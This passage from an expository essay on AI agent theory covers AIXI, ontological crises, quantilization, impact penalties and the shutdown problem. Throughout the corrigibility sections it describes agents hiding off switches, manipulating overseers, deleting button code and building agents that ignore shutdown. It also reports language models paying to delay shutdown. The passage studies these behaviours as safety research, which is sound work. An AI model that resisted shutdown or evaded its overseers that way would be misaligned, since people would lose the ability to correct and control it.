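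De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle square with the old second or third at about even odds. The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as we would hope.

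That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same method would have given a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether those utilities are correct depends on why the programmers cared about the second square, and neither model includes that reason. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

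Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people keep their values through such changes because they don't define those values in terms of fundamental physics. For example, a jeweller's idea of a diamond survived the discovery of quantum mechanics. But this doesn't help AIXI, because its programs need not contain anything like the jeweller's idea.

### Utility functions in place of rewards

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximize a utility function over histories instead of a sum of rewards. The designer can then choose the goal without using rewards.

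AIXI can't identify which programs will stop producing output, so it has to keep them among its hypotheses. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 60% to one of two possible observations and 30% to the other, leaving 10% unassigned. Under the usual sum of rewards, a program that stops gives no further reward. With a general utility function, someone has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that breaks off.

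We can treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and assign a utility to each history that ends early. Or we can treat it as ignorance, since the program may merely have failed to predict what comes next. For the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule that spreads the missing probability over possible continuations in whichever way gives the lowest expected utility.

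The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the environment has an even chance of stopping before it pays. The reward at step t is weighted by (1/2)^t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take action 2. The two readings agree when a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then pays nothing, as death does.

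Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance that the agent dies. They also acknowledge that interpreting it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. This leaves open what an agent with a general utility function should maximize.

Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future must make very little difference to utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Whichever step it chooses, it would get more utility by pressing one step later. Requiring continuity also rules out some natural goals, such as a utility of 1 for fetching the post at some point and 0 for never fetching it.

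The diamond problem remains because a history contains only the agent's actions and observations. If a room full of diamonds and a room full of convincing glass produce the same observations, any utility function over histories must give them the same score.

### Values for propositions

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) rejects the assumption that an agent must be able to evaluate complete worlds. It argues against the view that utility is a computable function of a full physical description of the universe. On this view, an agent that cares about beauty or diamonds needs a utility function that can find them in a description of quarks.

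Demski prefers a framework that goes back to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It gives a probability and a value to each proposition the agent can think about, such as "the stone in this ring is a diamond". There need not be any complete descriptions of the world, since it may always be possible to add more detail. The values must fit together, however. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = (P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

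Suppose the stone is a diamond with probability 0.7 and otherwise glass, and the agent values a diamond at 10 and glass at 0. Then "the stone is a diamond or glass" has a value of 7. If the agent later learns that carbon atoms come in lighter and heavier forms, it can split "the stone is a diamond" into more detailed propositions without having to rebuild its goal.

But the formula requires only that the values of the new propositions average 10. If the two forms are equally likely, the agent could value both at 10, or one at 15 and the other at 5. A reviewer of the essay concluded that the framework offers at most a hint of a solution to ontological crises. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the values of those propositions.

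Demski also wants to allow goals that are not continuous. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate this utility from a complete record of an endless future, because it has to keep looking until it finds a press. But an agent can still calculate its expected utility from probabilities. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it will never press the button, a 25% chance that it will press it on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. After three days without a press, the chance of "never" has risen to 8/9 and the expected utility has fallen to −7.8. The agent would press the button immediately.

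The reviewer replied that this works only because the probabilities are simple. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of what happens over any finite series of days, but not the probability that the button ever goes down, because this would require knowing how likely a random program is to halt. The reviewer also doubted that we need such goals.

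Demski also acknowledges that if waiting has some benefit, an agent with consistent beliefs could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Demski regards these beliefs as perfectly coherent, but says the endless delay can count as an alignment problem because the agent's builders might strongly object to it.

### How a bad prior can make AIXI follow any policy

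AIXI may not behave well even if its reward captures exactly what we want. Its definition doesn't specify which universal machine to use, and this choice determines the length of each program and therefore its weight. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a fixed number of bits, which adds only a limited number of errors.

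Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always pull the left lever", they construct a prior, or set of initial beliefs, that makes AIXI stick to that policy. The construction uses rewards between 0 and 1 and scales the value of a policy to the same range. It has three steps.

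1. Start with AIXI's ordinary mixture of all programs, ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent keeps pulling left. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever.
3. Choose a small number ε and use the new mixture ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

The new mixture still gives every program some weight, so it is a valid universal prior. With ε = 0.1, AIXI puts 10/11 of its belief in ν and 1/11 in ξ. It expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from pulling the right lever, because under ν it would get no reward from then on. If it expects 0.4 from the left lever, it pulls left. Doing so doesn't change its beliefs, because ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as it pulls left. AIXI will never test ν's prediction about the right lever unless the left lever's expected value falls to about 0.1 or below.

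Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI correctly predict only every third bit of a sequence, which is worse than random guessing. For agents with a fixed lifetime, they also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good, because the environment scrambles the agent's actions with random bits.

Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine also run on ours with only a few extra bits would not rule out such machines, because the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits when ε = 0.1. Requiring short translations in both directions makes bias harder to hide, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine for the comparison. Leike and Hutter think we should regard their bad machines as unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

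### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These results undermine two earlier claims about AIXI. The first concerns a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a different prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure's prior can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

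The second claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. This argument resembles inventing a utility function for a twitching creature, except that here we invent an environment.

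A milder form of the problem arises even with ordinary beliefs, without a dogmatic prior that nobody would choose. Suppose AIXI faces the two levers indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.6. Always pulling left is worth 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10. Trying the right lever first is worth 0.8·(0 + 0.6·10) + 0.2·25 = 9.8. So AIXI pulls left, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. It will never try the right lever, even if that lever would give a reward of 10 every time. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, which is one of the few guarantees that still hold.

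An agent that explores more can do better in the long run. BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, eventually performs as well as the best policy on average, whatever prior it starts with. Leike proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current situation. A household robot that burns down the flat while exploring can easily meet this standard, because no policy could do much better from then on. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are probably very harmful. They leave open what a good standard for a general agent would be.

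### An agent outside its own world

AIXI stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. It affects the world only through its actions, and nothing in the world can change how it thinks. Suppose the household robot's computer is in the bathroom. AIXI's hypotheses can include a flood after which the robot sees nothing more, but not one in which water damages the computer and changes the robot's choices, because the formula assumes that AIXI will always pick the best action. A real robot is an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on.

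AIXI also cannot appear among its own hypotheses, since these are all computer programs and AIXI is not one. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI must be far larger than any world it learns about, whereas an embedded agent is always smaller than its world. Even a good approximation of AIXI would not tell such an agent how to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant don't object merely because nobody can run AIXI, since an impractical model can still help us understand practical systems.

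The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this version Joint AIXI. It applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so the agent's actions become evidence about which hypothesis is true. This prior gives every finite sequence of actions a nonzero probability, which avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem.

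Researchers had generally assumed without proof that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter find a very simple environment that is a problem for it, in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability Joint AIXI's prior gives to this copying falls towards zero over time, whereas in ordinary AIXI's prior it always stays above some fixed positive number.

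In the proof, an adversary causes the failure by picking a sequence of actions that no computer program can generate. Joint AIXI might never choose these actions itself, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter also show that with a small change, rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, the agent eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether this also holds for environments with randomness.

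### Agents that predict themselves and one another

Self-prediction is harder when there are several agents. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Each agent's best response may be missing from the other's list. If we add it, the other agent's beliefs change, and so may its best response, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. To solve this, each list must already contain the other agent's best response. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem, because each agent must give nonzero probability to what the other really does.

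One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, though it still requires unlimited computation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative in which agents have beliefs about entire universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. The first part of the theory assumes a grain of truth. The second part introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method that lets agents reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same method. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor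 exists, which justifies the grain-of-truth assumption for a class that includes all computable universes.

Because these agents treat their own actions as evidence, they can cooperate in games where refusing is the rational choice under standard game theory. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both do and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Refusing earns more points whatever the other agent does, so under standard theory both should refuse. But if an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from refusing, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. Two copies of the same program should expect to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours such expectations, since a universe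 with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

This step depends on a disputed principle, evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that, taken as evidence about the world, indicates the best expected outcome. Its main rival, causal decision theory, considers only an action's effects. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so someone who accepts the causal theory will regard the cooperation as a mistake.

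When an agent's prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions of what actually happens become accurate, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may stay wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, but they need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarity. The theory also keeps rewards as the goal, so someone would still have to build the diamond detector.

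## Why simple everyday tasks are hard to specify for a maximizer

A diamond maker has to recognize diamonds in whatever model of the world it comes to use. A robot that fills a tub has an easier task, because a sensor can measure the water. Suppose the robot knows exactly what a full tub is and has the utility function from the first section, which is 1 if the tub is full and 0 if it is not. An expected utility maximizer with this goal still won't stop once it has filled the tub.

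### Why the robot keeps checking

The robot can't be certain that the tub is full, since its sensor may be faulty or the plug may leak. Suppose it is 90% sure. Each time it measures the water again and adds more if necessary, its remaining doubt falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Check | Probability that the tub is full | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% → 99% | 0.09 |
| Second | 99% → 99.9% | 0.009 |
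| Third | 99.9% → 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Fourth | 99.99% → 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The gains shrink but never reach zero, and stopping gains nothing, so the robot goes on checking.

Nate Soares makes this point about an enchanted broom filling a cauldron in a talk that MIRI published. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success will keep using spare resources, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Although its utility is capped at 1, the goal is open-ended because the broom maximizes expected utility and can always make success slightly more likely.

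One fix is to penalize the robot for effort. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the first two are worth making and the third is not, so the robot stops at 99.9%. The designer can change the stopping point by changing the penalty. At 0.1 per check the robot doesn't check at all, and at 0.00001 it checks four times.

But the robot now loses utility for each action it takes, whatever the results. Leaving the tap at a trickle takes no further action and keeps the tub full even if the plug leaks. If this raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the robot gains 0.0009 with no added penalty while water runs over the edge. At the start, it could also use one action to set up a second machine to do all the checking, which would gain almost 0.1 for a penalty of 0.001.

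We could add a penalty for a wet floor. Soares does this for the broom, subtracting 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies, adding 0.2 if the result is funny, and noting that the list should go on much longer. Gaps in the list matter because, as he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell explaining, a system that optimizes a function of many variables will often set the ones its goal doesn't depend on to extreme values, and we may care about any of those.

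In Russell's version of the problem, a robot has to fetch coffee. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) quotes his summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot filling a bath also has a reason to avoid being switched off. If there is a 1% chance that the owner will switch it off before the tub is full, hiding the switch is worth up to 0.01, more than the second check.

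So the owner's request implied at least four things that the formula leaves out:

- an end, after which the robot does nothing more about the tub;
- limited effort, even if more effort would make success slightly more likely;
- no side effects, such as a wet floor or a barricaded bathroom;
- acceptance of being stopped, if she changes her mind.

It is easy to build something that fills a container and stops. The float valve in a toilet cistern does this because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't try to make any outcome more probable. It is harder to get the same behaviour from an agent that can think of many plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

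### Aiming for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described an alternative to maximizing that he called satisficing. The agent sets a threshold and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches it. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot can stop after the first check.

However, the rule doesn't choose among the plans that pass. "Fill the tub and turn off the tap" passes, but so does "fill the tub, barricade the door and leave the tap at a trickle", and a robot that finds the second plan first may carry it out. Sometimes no plan passes. If the plug is so worn that no plan has more than a 95% chance of success, the robot needs another rule, and if that rule is to pick the best plan available, the robot is a maximizer again. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) considers targets on several criteria at once. A limit on water use would rule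 out the trickle, but such limits cover only what someone thought to list.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, limits the agent to plans that resemble ones we already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program told to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability. For the tub, this could be how often human housekeepers use each plan.
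2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the best plans that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and pick one of them at random in proportion to its base probability.

Suppose the housekeepers are equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans. One plan, leaving the tap at a trickle overnight, floods the bathroom but scores highest because the tub is almost certain to be full. A maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of flooding the bathroom. A robot that copied the housekeepers would have a 0.1% chance.

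In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given plan. The expected harm of any kind we forgot to include in the utility function is therefore at most 1/q times what the housekeepers would cause. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility among all rules with this cap on probabilities. In the tub task, many plans may have the same score, so the cut-off can fall within a tie. A formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles this by dividing the remaining probability among the tied plans in proportion to the base distribution.

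Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but ask where the trusted distribution would come from. If the base distribution consists of random movements of the robot's arm, hardly any plans fill the tub, and we have no reason to trust those that do. The risk also grows with repetition. If the chance of a flood is 1% per bath, the chance of at least one flood in 100 baths is 63%, compared with about 10% for the housekeepers.

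Another drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely finds a plan much better than what people already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting the amount of optimization would restrict an agent's planning too uniformly to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, which developers do by never adjusting the system during training based on outcomes beyond a fixed time. A robot trained this way gets no credit for a strange step whose benefit appears only an hour later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval of individual steps, stopped language-model agents from gaming their rewards through multi-step plans.

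### Penalties for side effects

We can subtract a penalty for changing the world instead of limiting the search. The designer can't list every possible change, so she needs a general measure of impact. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which compares how easily the robot can reach each state of the world now with how easily it could have reached that state if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states.

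Suppose only three states count: an undamaged floor, folded towels and an empty tub. If the robot does nothing, all three hold, so each has a reachability of 1. After a clean fill, emptying the tub takes one step, which lowers the reachability of the empty tub to 0.9 and gives a penalty of 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03. After a flood, the floorboards are permanently warped, and refolding the towels and emptying the tub take one step each. The reachabilities are then 0, 0.9 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.2/3 = 0.4, far more than the robot could gain from a trickling tap.

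Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. For each one, we work out how well the robot could achieve it after an action and how well it could after doing nothing:

penalty = average over the auxiliary goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Suppose the robot could achieve a value of 0.5 on each auxiliary goal, and stealing the caretaker's master key would raise each value to 0.8. The penalty for the theft would be 0.3. Under relative reachability, the theft would have no penalty, because the key only makes more states reachable.

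Both measures depend on what "doing nothing" means, which causes problems when the tap is already running. If we compare each action with doing nothing from this moment on, the robot gets no penalty for leaving the tap open, because that is doing nothing. We could instead penalize the robot when it opens the tap, based on what we predict would happen if it did nothing afterwards. But this prediction includes a flood, even though the robot intends to close the tap, and a large enough penalty would stop it from running a bath. Or we could compare the flat with how it would be if the robot had never acted. A flood is then penalized only if it happens, but the full tub is penalized too. If the robot gets its utility as soon as the tub is full, it can then reduce the penalty by pulling the plug.

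The designer must also choose how heavily to weight the penalty. If the weight is too low, the robot allows a flood, and if it is too high, the robot never touches the tap. A general measure also doesn't distinguish changes that matter from changes nobody minds, such as breaking an egg for an omelet, even though the egg can never be restored.

### A price for being switched off

If the other safeguards fail, the owner can still press an off switch, as long as the robot lets her. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the idea, a corrigible agent not only tolerates the switch but also doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair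 broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

The simplest approach is to give shutdown a utility of its own. Let s be this utility and p the probability that the owner presses the button. If the robot expects 0.95 from carrying on, its total expected utility is

(1 − p)·0.95 + p·s

Suppose p is 5%.

- If s = 0, hiding the button and so reducing p to 0 gains 0.05·0.95 = 0.0475. The robot has a reason to prevent its shutdown.
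- If s = 1, making sure that she presses the button gains 0.95·0.05 = 0.0475. The robot has a reason to cause its shutdown, for instance by swinging a hammer near the mirror.
- If s = 0.95, p makes no difference.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case of high shutdown utility, in which an agent receives negative rewards until it shuts down and 0 from then on. The agent will shut itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that they can answer the worry that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down. With this goal, the robot would fill the tub because its owner switches it off afterwards.

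A fixed s can't stay at exactly the right level. If the water pressure drops and the robot's chance of success falls to 70%, a shutdown utility of 0.95 is suddenly too high. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI system indifferent to an event that it would otherwise want to control. His scenario is a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it turns against people. Soares gives a later version with a compensation θ that the agent recalculates:

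U = U_normal if nobody presses the button, and U_suspend + θ if somebody does

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

U_normal is the utility for the task, and U_suspend is the utility for being suspended. Each maximum is the most the agent can expect from that utility. If the robot can suspend itself with certainty, the maximum for U_suspend is 1, so θ starts at 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 and falls to −0.3 when the pressure drops. The robot never gains by influencing the button.

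The robot also never gains by keeping the button working. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent with a good switch should not want to prevent a press or to cause one, and it should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The compensation meets only the first two conditions. Because a press makes no difference to its expected utility, the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If the wire comes loose and fixing it would reduce the robot's utility by 0.001, the robot leaves it loose. Soares adds that such an agent would approve a software update that deleted the button's code, or build other agents that ignored the button.

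According to the LessWrong article *utility indifference*, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found an argument that this version of the compensation is flawed. The article treats the minus sign in front of a utility function as a warning, and here anything that makes suspension harder to achieve raises θ. The designer must also define suspension without loopholes. A robot that starts another machine to fill the tub and then switches itself off may fit the definition, but that isn't what the owner meant.

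### Reasons to let the owner decide

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach. In their off-switch game, the robot lets its owner switch it off because she knows something it doesn't. The robot tries to maximize her utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act immediately, do nothing, or propose an action and let her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

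Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner wants a bath, in which case filling the tub is worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she is storing books in the tub, in which case filling it is worth −20.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6·10 − 0.4·20 = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Deferring to her is worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6, because she stops the robot if there are books in the tub.

If the owner always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, because it lets the robot act when acting is good for her and avoids the loss when it would not be.

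This argument weakens if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6·0.8·10 − 0.4·0.2·20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the robot is certain that she wants a bath, deferring is worth 8 and acting immediately is worth 10, so it ignores the switch. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if people make mistakes, a robot stays under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. A robot that has learned a lot about its owner therefore has less reason to defer, and a robot that is confident but wrong has no reason to defer.

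The result also assumes that the owner has the information she needs to decide whether to switch the robot off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which each side has private information. For example, the robot may have seen that the books are in a waterproof box, while the owner hasn't seen this and would switch it off. If the robot can't tell her about the box, it serves her better by avoiding the switch. But the paper points out that the payoffs may leave out some of what a person prefers, partly because most formalisms can't express all human preferences. A robot that avoids the switch to increase her payoff might then do something she would object to.

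Benavoli and colleagues find another problem in how developers collect preferences. To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers and ask which is better, without allowing "I can't compare them". A person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently from one day to the next. The robot then treats her as error-prone, although nothing is wrong with her preferences, and a robot without uncertainty will act without deferring to her. Once people can leave options unranked, deferring to a rational person is again never worse than the alternatives.

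### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent learns the wrong goal. It starts from his theorem about an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. The theorem applies when the agent's preferences meet several standard conditions and it cares about interfering with the button only for the results. Such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the results of staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the results of shutting down.

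An agent with complete preferences can escape this only if it likes both results exactly equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this to a knife edge, because the slightest improvement to either result gives the agent a preference. He therefore suggests training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent might prefer a ten-minute run that fills the tub to one that doesn't, but it would have no preference between either of these and any twenty-minute run, however good or bad.

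Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random. This raises the worry that an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. He answers that a competent agent never treats the length of its run as certain. Resisting changes the probabilities of different lengths without making any of them impossible, so the agent is choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and it can prefer one to the other.

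Which one the agent prefers depends on a further principle, which Thornley calls neutrality. He illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel determines your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to make one more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't spend resources to make one length more likely.

His numerical example is an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow its shutdown or resist it.

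| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 90%) | 3 paperclips (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 10%) | 2 paperclips (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

A maximizer resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at each length.

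Neutrality therefore rules out resistance only if resisting would leave the agent with fewer paperclips at some length. If resisting brought in more paperclips at every length, the agent would resist. The proposal also leaves the agent free to build other agents that aren't neutral if this helps at every length, though it wouldn't give up paperclips to hide them. Thornley again answers the money-pump objection by saying that an agent can make a plan and stick to it.

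Thorstad questions whether the shutdown problem is as hard as Thornley thinks. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked. An artificial agent could likewise generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down when asked. The request is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so an agent that cares about what people want would not be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request, although Thornley's theorem assumes that it is. Thornley agrees that we should train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, but he doubts that we can rely on it. What counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences, so it is much harder to measure than the length of a run. For example, a robot is resisting if it delays its shutdown by manipulating its owner, but not if it delays it by pleasing her.

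### Training for neutrality

Standard training tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, so neutrality about run length needs a special reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced one called DReST and tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. An agent plays the same grid many times, each time choosing how long the run lasts. Its reward grows with the share of the coins available in a run of that length that it collects, and shrinks if it has often chosen that length before. The agent can't see which lengths it chose earlier, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

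Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, extended the tests to neural networks. They first trained agents on grids with a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on new grids for "usefulness", the share of available coins an agent collects given the run length it chose, and "neutrality", how evenly it chooses between run lengths. With two training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.74 on usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, where 1 is the maximum. Agents with an ordinary reward were far less neutral. They were also less useful on the new grids, although they did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

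They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. One test used 500 new prompts of this kind. Another used 500 prompts unlike any in the training, in which the model could give something up to make a longer run more likely, as in the paperclip example.

| Measure, before → after training | Qwen | Llama |
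|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% → 29.7% | 41.8% → 22.7% |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0% |

In the second test, Llama moved further from 50% and Qwen moved past it, so the change isn't just increased randomness. But a neutral agent would never pay, and a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still pay on more than a fifth of the prompts. In extra tests, Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying was better at every length, so it had learned something broader than neutrality. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to extend its run 91% of the time before training and 47% after. All these models were choosing answers about coins and scores,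 so the experiments don't test whether a capable agent pursuing a goal over hours would stay neutral.

Thorstad also objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose 1 coin is available in a short run and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses between the runs at random and then collects everything scores perfectly but averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 100. The gap can be as large as we like. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test ordinary usefulness too. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, because they pursue their goals as if they couldn't affect when they will be shut down. This suits a robot running a bath, unless an empty battery counts as a shutdown. In that case the robot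 wouldn't spend a minute recharging so that it could finish.

### Strict priority for the shutdown command

Benavoli and colleagues keep the idea that preferences may be incomplete, but for shutdown they rely on a strict priority. They first show that the utility of shutting down has to depend on whether someone has asked for it. If the robot gets a bonus for shutting down regardless of what its owner says, it will shut down without being asked, and if the bonus is for staying on, it will ignore her requests to shut down. A robot can easily learn a utility that lacks this dependence. If the training data don't record whether people had asked for a shutdown, it learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common.

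A bonus for obeying must also outweigh what the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and each household task is worth 1. A robot that could finish 11 more tasks by ignoring the command would ignore it. Enough tasks would outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 5, so an obedient robot would have no reason to do its tasks well.

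Their solution is a lexicographic utility like the earlier one for floods, with obedience to the shutdown command as the first entry and the value of the robot's tasks as the second. Benavoli and colleagues say this works better for shutdown than for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a strict ban would prevent a robot from driving to fetch coffee. A shutdown command is clearer, but the surroundings have to be ready for it. A plane needs a pilot when the autopilot switches off, and a tub-filling robot that shuts down while the tap is running floods the bathroom.

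In their model, the robot's action directly determines whether it shuts down. A real robot might fail to receive or obey the command, so the difficulty with the tub returns for the top-priority goal of obeying it. If checking the button again raises the probability of obedience from 99.9% to 99.99%, a robot that gives obedience strict priority will make that check before running any bath.

### The case for a better utility function

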